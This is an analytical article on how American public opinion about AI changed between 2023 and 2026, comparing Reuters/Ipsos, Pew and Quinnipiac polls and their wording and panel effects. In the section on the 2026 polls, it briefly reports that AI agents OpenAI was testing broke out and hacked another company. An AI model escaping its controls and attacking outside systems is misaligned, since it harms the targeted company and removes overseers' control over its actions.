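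Ipsos worded the education item positively, asking respondents whether they agreed that AI "will improve education". While 36% agreed, 40% disagreed, with almost no difference between the parties. Reuters called this a split, which is fair, but the 40% may include people who expect AI to change education very little as well as those who expect it to do harm.

Of those polled, 37% agreed and 39% disagreed with another favourable statement, that AI could one day be "a source of companionship or emotional support". Since 66% were concerned about AI companions replacing in-person relationships, at least a few people must have agreed with the statement and also had this concern. They may think that AI companions will be good enough to tempt people away from each other.

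These two results also help in judging the rest of the poll, because the favourable statements would have won majorities too if respondents had been agreeing with nearly everything. Some may still have agreed out of habit, in which case even the 36% is too high.

### Electricity and data centers

The wording of the electricity question changed between August 2025 and June 2026. In the earlier version, 61% were concerned about the amount of electricity AI requires. In the later one, 77% were concerned that this "could make electricity more expensive", including 48% who were very concerned. Higher bills affect people directly, so the new wording alone could explain much of the difference.

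The June poll also asked which everyday expense respondents most wanted Congress to deal with. Despite the high level of concern, only 4% chose electricity, compared with 26% for healthcare and 21% for housing.

Data centers were more divisive. In the June poll, 21% supported building new ones in the United States and 44% were opposed. Support fell to 14% for building one in the respondent's own community, while opposition rose to 57%, including 40% who were strongly opposed. Majorities of both Republicans (51%) and Democrats (66%) opposed a local data center. Before asking, Ipsos explained that data centers also run streaming and cloud services, so respondents may have objected to a large building nearby and its demand for power, regardless of whether it was used for AI.

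### Support for regulation and penalties

Responses to the policy items favoured more government control. In May 2023, 62% agreed with a financial penalty for companies that replace workers with AI. In another Ipsos survey, which AI Impacts lists as published in March 2023, 64% agreed that the government should act to prevent potential job losses from AI, and 19% disagreed. The August 2025 topline does not include the penalty statement, so there is no later result to compare with the 62%. Its item codes skip from 3 to 5, and the missing fourth item is probably the penalty, since the 2023 list had four statements.

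In August 2025, Ipsos found that 61% of Americans agreed that the government should regulate AI "to ensure economic stability", while 17% disagreed. When the stated purpose was "to ensure public safety", 68% agreed and 14% disagreed. Ipsos described this as support from a bipartisan majority, and the party results support that description, with 62% of Republicans agreeing on economic stability and 69% on public safety.

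Both statements mention an attractive goal, such as public safety, but no drawbacks like slower innovation or higher prices. In Monmouth University's January 2023 poll, 55% favoured and 41% opposed a more concrete proposal, a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

The August 2025 poll also included a reversed question, a check that was missing for the humanity statement. Asked about "placing fewer restrictions around how AI systems are developed and used", 26% of respondents were in favour and 70% were opposed, as were 67% of Republicans. People who supported regulation only out of a habit of agreeing should have supported looser rules too.

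Unlike the question about regulating AI for public safety, the question about fewer restrictions had no "don't know" option. Among people who gave an opinion, 83% agreed with regulating AI for public safety and 73% opposed fewer restrictions. Some of that 10-point difference may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, and some from the appeal of the words "public safety". A large majority still opposed fewer restrictions, even though agreeing with the proposal would have meant supporting them.

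## Whether concern about AI rose between 2023 and 2026

Ipsos has repeated four of its May 2023 items on AI in later Reuters/Ipsos polls. It asked three of them again in August 2025, and agreement that AI is harmful had fallen slightly or stayed the same. It asked the fourth again in June 2026, and concern had risen by 5 points.

| Item | May 2023 | Later poll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects may risk the future of humankind | 61% agreed | 58% (August 2025) | Down 3 points |
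| AI is bad for humanity | 52% agreed | 47% (August 2025) | Down 5 points |
| AI will have consequences people can't control | 67% agreed | 67% (August 2025) | None |
| The increased use of AI | 68% concerned | 73% (June 2026) | Up 5 points |

Each item is worded the same way in the toplines. The respondents are less comparable, because Ipsos interviewed members of opt-in panels in 2023 and switched to KnowledgePanel, its randomly recruited panel, before the later polls. Differences this small could come from the switch alone.

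### From 61% to 58%

In May 2023, 61% agreed with the statement about humankind's future, 22% disagreed and 17% didn't know. In August 2025, Ipsos found that 58% agreed and 20% disagreed, while 20% didn't know and 2% skipped the question. Agreement and disagreement both fell, and the group without an opinion grew from 17% to 22%. Among people who took a side, agreement hardly moved:

May 2023: 61 / (61 + 22) ≈ 73%

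August 2025: 58 / (58 + 20) ≈ 74%

The 3-point fall is just large enough to count as a real change rather than chance, but only if the published percentages are exact. Ipsos gave margins of error of ±1.8 points for 2023 and ±1.5 for 2025, which combine to about ±2.3 points for the difference (or ±2.5, using the rounded 2 points that Reuters published for 2023). Because Ipsos rounds percentages to whole numbers, the unrounded fall could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and a fall near 2 points would be within the margin of error.

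The option to skip the question also affects the comparison. The 2023 answers add up to 100% without any skipped, so respondents that year may have had to choose an answer. Leaving out the 2% who skipped in 2025 raises agreement that year to 59% and reduces the fall to 2 points.

Agreement with the other two statements moved in opposite directions. Among people with an opinion, agreement that AI is bad for humanity fell from 64% to 60%, while agreement that its consequences will be uncontrollable rose from 79% to 83%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. By 2025, more people may have found AI useful, and more may also have doubted that anyone could control it. But because agreement rose for one statement, fell for another and stayed level for the third, the August 2025 poll is poor evidence for a general rise or fall in concern.

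Neither account published soon after the poll compared its results with those from 2023. The Ipsos release featured the 67% on uncontrollable consequences and left out both statements about humanity. Government Technology reported all three but described agreement as fear, writing that 58% "feared" for humankind and 67% were "afraid" of uncontrollable consequences. A reader who compared those figures with the 2023 ones would be comparing fear with agreement, although respondents had answered the same question both times.

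### What a change of panel can do

The 2.3-point range is valid only if both polls used random samples, and the 2023 poll did not. The July 2023 poll suggests how large the error could be, since its figure for using ChatGPT at work was 12 points higher than Pew Research Center's. The questions differed, so the panels may not explain the whole gap. Still, an error a quarter of that size would be enough to make no change look like a fall from 61% to 58%.

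Careless answers are another possible cause. If inattentive respondents tend to choose "agree", they inflate agreement with every statement. If 5% of the 2023 respondents did this, agreement among the other 95% that AI may risk humankind's future would have been (61 − 5) / 95, or about 59%, and most of the fall by 2025 would disappear. Under the same assumption, agreement about uncontrollable consequences would have risen by about 2 points instead of staying level, and agreement that AI is bad for humanity would still have fallen by 2 or 3 points.

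The 5% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real share, but some people in that poll agreed with two nearly opposite statements about the debt ceiling, which suggests it was above zero. To measure the effect of the switch, Ipsos would have to ask both kinds of panel the same questions in the same week, and the toplines contain no such test for AI. A real change of several points between 2023 and 2025, in either direction, could therefore be hidden in these results.

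The surrounding questions also changed. In the August 2025 topline, the statements come directly after four items on harms from AI, including permanent job loss and political chaos. The 2023 poll had only one such item, on the increased use of AI. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the 2025 group had spent longer thinking about the dangers of AI, which would tend to raise agreement.

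### Democrats and Republicans changed places

The overall figure changed little, while the figures within the parties changed much more. Republicans were the most likely to agree that AI may risk humankind's future in May 2023, but Democrats were by August 2025.

| Agreed that AI may risk humankind's future | May 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 67% | 58% |
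| Independents | 60% | 57% |

The margin of error for a change within one party is about 4 points, so the Democratic rise and the Republican fall are both probably too large to be due to chance. The switch of panels doesn't easily explain them either, because a panel with fewer careless respondents should have lowered agreement in both parties. However, the old panel could have been unrepresentative of Democrats in one way and of Republicans in another.

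A more likely explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden was in office during the first poll and Donald Trump, who favours fast AI development, during the second. People may worry more about where the country is heading when the party they oppose is in charge. In the same August 2025 poll, Democrats were also far more concerned than Republicans about a recession. Ipsos did not ask respondents why they thought AI was dangerous, so this remains a guess. The overall share changed little, from 61% to 58%, but the gap between the parties swung by 15 points.

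### The rise from 68% to 73%

After the June 2026 poll, Reuters reported that 73% of respondents were worried about the increased use of AI, which it called "a slightly higher share" than the 68% of three years earlier. The share who were "very concerned" rose from 33% to 38%, while the share who were "somewhat concerned" stayed at 35%.

A five-point rise is about twice what chance alone would explain, using the same 2.3-point range. The answer options probably don't explain the rise either. In the June 2026 topline, 18% were not concerned, 7% were not sure and 2% skipped the question. Excluding the last two groups, 80% were concerned. If the 2023 question had no "not sure" option and nobody skipped it, the comparable figure for that year is 68%, and the rise was 12 points. If as many people avoided the question in 2023 as in 2026, the 2023 figure is 75%, and the rise was 5 points.

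Reuters did not mention that Ipsos had changed panels. As with the statements about humanity, the old panel's result could have been several points too high or too low. The surrounding items also differed. In 2023 the item was in a list with gun violence, immigration and the national debt, while in 2026 it was listed with three other items about AI, after a set of questions on data centers. The phrase "increased use" may also have changed in meaning. In May 2023 it could mean that some people had begun trying ChatGPT. By June 2026, 40% of adults said that regularly using AI described them at least somewhat well, so an increase from that level implies a much larger role for AI in daily life.

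"Slightly higher" was a fair description, and concern probably rose. But people can be concerned about the increased use of AI without opposing AI. In the June poll, 36% said the statement that rapid growth in the use of AI is mainly good for the country described their view at least somewhat well, while 61% said it did not. Since 73% were concerned about the growth of AI, at least 9% of adults were concerned about it and also thought it mainly good.

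The rise also doesn't contradict the level results from August 2025, because the later poll came ten months afterwards and used a different question. No published AI question has the same wording in both of these large KnowledgePanel polls, so they can't directly show whether concern rose between them.

### The polls of March to September 2026

In March 2026 Ipsos started asking in the Reuters polls whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 39% called the impact negative in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. Only 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer.

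The September poll interviewed 1,277 adults, with a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between the two months is about 4 points, so chance could easily account for the rise. A record high in such a short series is also weak evidence of a trend. If Ipsos asked the question every month from March, there would be seven readings, and the latest would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion had not changed.

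The 39% is lower than the 73% who were concerned in June, but the two questions are about different times. People can be concerned about what AI will do while thinking its effects so far are mixed or hard to judge.

The September poll followed alarming news about AI. As Lange noted, OpenAI had disclosed that summer that AI agents it was testing had broken out and hacked another company. Earlier in September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Of those polled, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. A 55% majority thought a slowdown would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

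That is not clearly a change from 2023. In a June 2023 YouGov poll listed by AI Impacts, 56% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 20% opposed it. A six-month pause is a more definite proposal than slowing down, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but a majority already favoured some kind of delay in 2023.

When the September poll asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. Only 4% gave neither answer, compared with 32% on the slowdown question, so respondents probably had no "not sure" option. They also didn't have to say how much of a lead they would give up for safety. An Ipsos poll from April 2023, also listed by AI Impacts, found nearly the same split on a different choice, with 75% saying "unchecked development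 of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down and 21% saying the opposite.

Support for a strong federal role may have grown. In another Ipsos poll from April 2023, 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI and 49% a minor one. According to Lange, most respondents in September 2026 said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. Lange gives no percentage, and setting standards is only one part of oversight, so the size of any increase is uncertain.

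### "Disaster" and "serious harm"

Lange's headline came from another item in the September poll, in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. In the headline, this became three out of four Americans saying the companies were "not doing enough to prevent disaster".

Serious harm covers much more than disaster, so the 73% could include people who worry about fraud, job losses or children's use of chatbots but don't expect a catastrophe. The story also described the Anthropic resignation and quoted Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Readers could easily take the 73% as agreement with that warning, which the poll item did not mention.

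Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a reworked version on the news site bdnews24, changed the finding again, reporting that 73% "believe" the companies have not gone far enough, where Lange had written "worry". The "new high" in its headline was the 39% who called AI's impact negative. That figure reflects a judgement about society rather than anxiety, and the series was only six months old. Both stories paraphrase the questions, so it is unclear whether respondents rated their concern or agreed with a statement.

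### Pew's longer series

Pew Research Center began its series of polls on AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pew asks respondents whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2023). It randomizes the order of the first two answers. Pew published the results in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

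| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the increase in concern came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI also grew, from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the next summer. Much of the rise in concern may therefore have come before the first Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI, in May 2023, but Pew's data can't show how much because its 2023 survey didn't begin until July 31.

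Pew Research Center's figures barely changed from 2023 to 2025, which supports the view that the small falls in the Reuters/Ipsos results don't reflect a real decline in concern. Pew's evidence is stronger here because its panel was already randomly recruited in 2023.

Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023, while the Reuters/Ipsos figure for concern rose from 68% to 73%. The Reuters/Ipsos increase was entirely in the "very concerned" group. Pew's question would tend not to capture that kind of change, because a person who was already more concerned than excited gives the same answer after becoming far more worried. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is also higher than Pew's because it includes people who are concerned but equally excited, whom Pew counts separately.

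### Jobs and daily life in the Quinnipiac polls

Concern rose most clearly on questions about specific effects. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated several questions from its April 2025 poll, including one for workers that it had also asked in May 2023.

| Answer | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | Not asked | 56% | 70% |
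| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Not asked | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Not asked | 54% | 64% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 24% | 21% | 30% |

The margin of error for a difference between two random samples of 1,000 adults would be 4 or 5 points, so the 14-point rise on job opportunities is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the rise on daily life came from people making up their minds, since the share without an answer fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who took a side, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%.

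Quinnipiac, like Pew, asked people to predict what would happen to jobs, while Ipsos asked whether they were concerned about permanent job loss, so Quinnipiac's 70% and Ipsos's 71% measure different things. The share expecting fewer jobs also rose in Pew's surveys, by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, even though Pew's measure of concern and excitement stayed level.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that views of AI soured even as more people used it. The share of adults who had used AI to research a topic grew from 37% to 51% in the same eleven months.

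Only the question for workers covers the whole period. Workers' concern about their own jobs was slightly lower in April 2025 than in May 2023, then rose by 9 points in less than a year. The Reuters/Ipsos polls show a similar pattern, with little change by August 2025 and more concern by June 2026. This similarity makes it less likely that the new panel alone explains the later rise.
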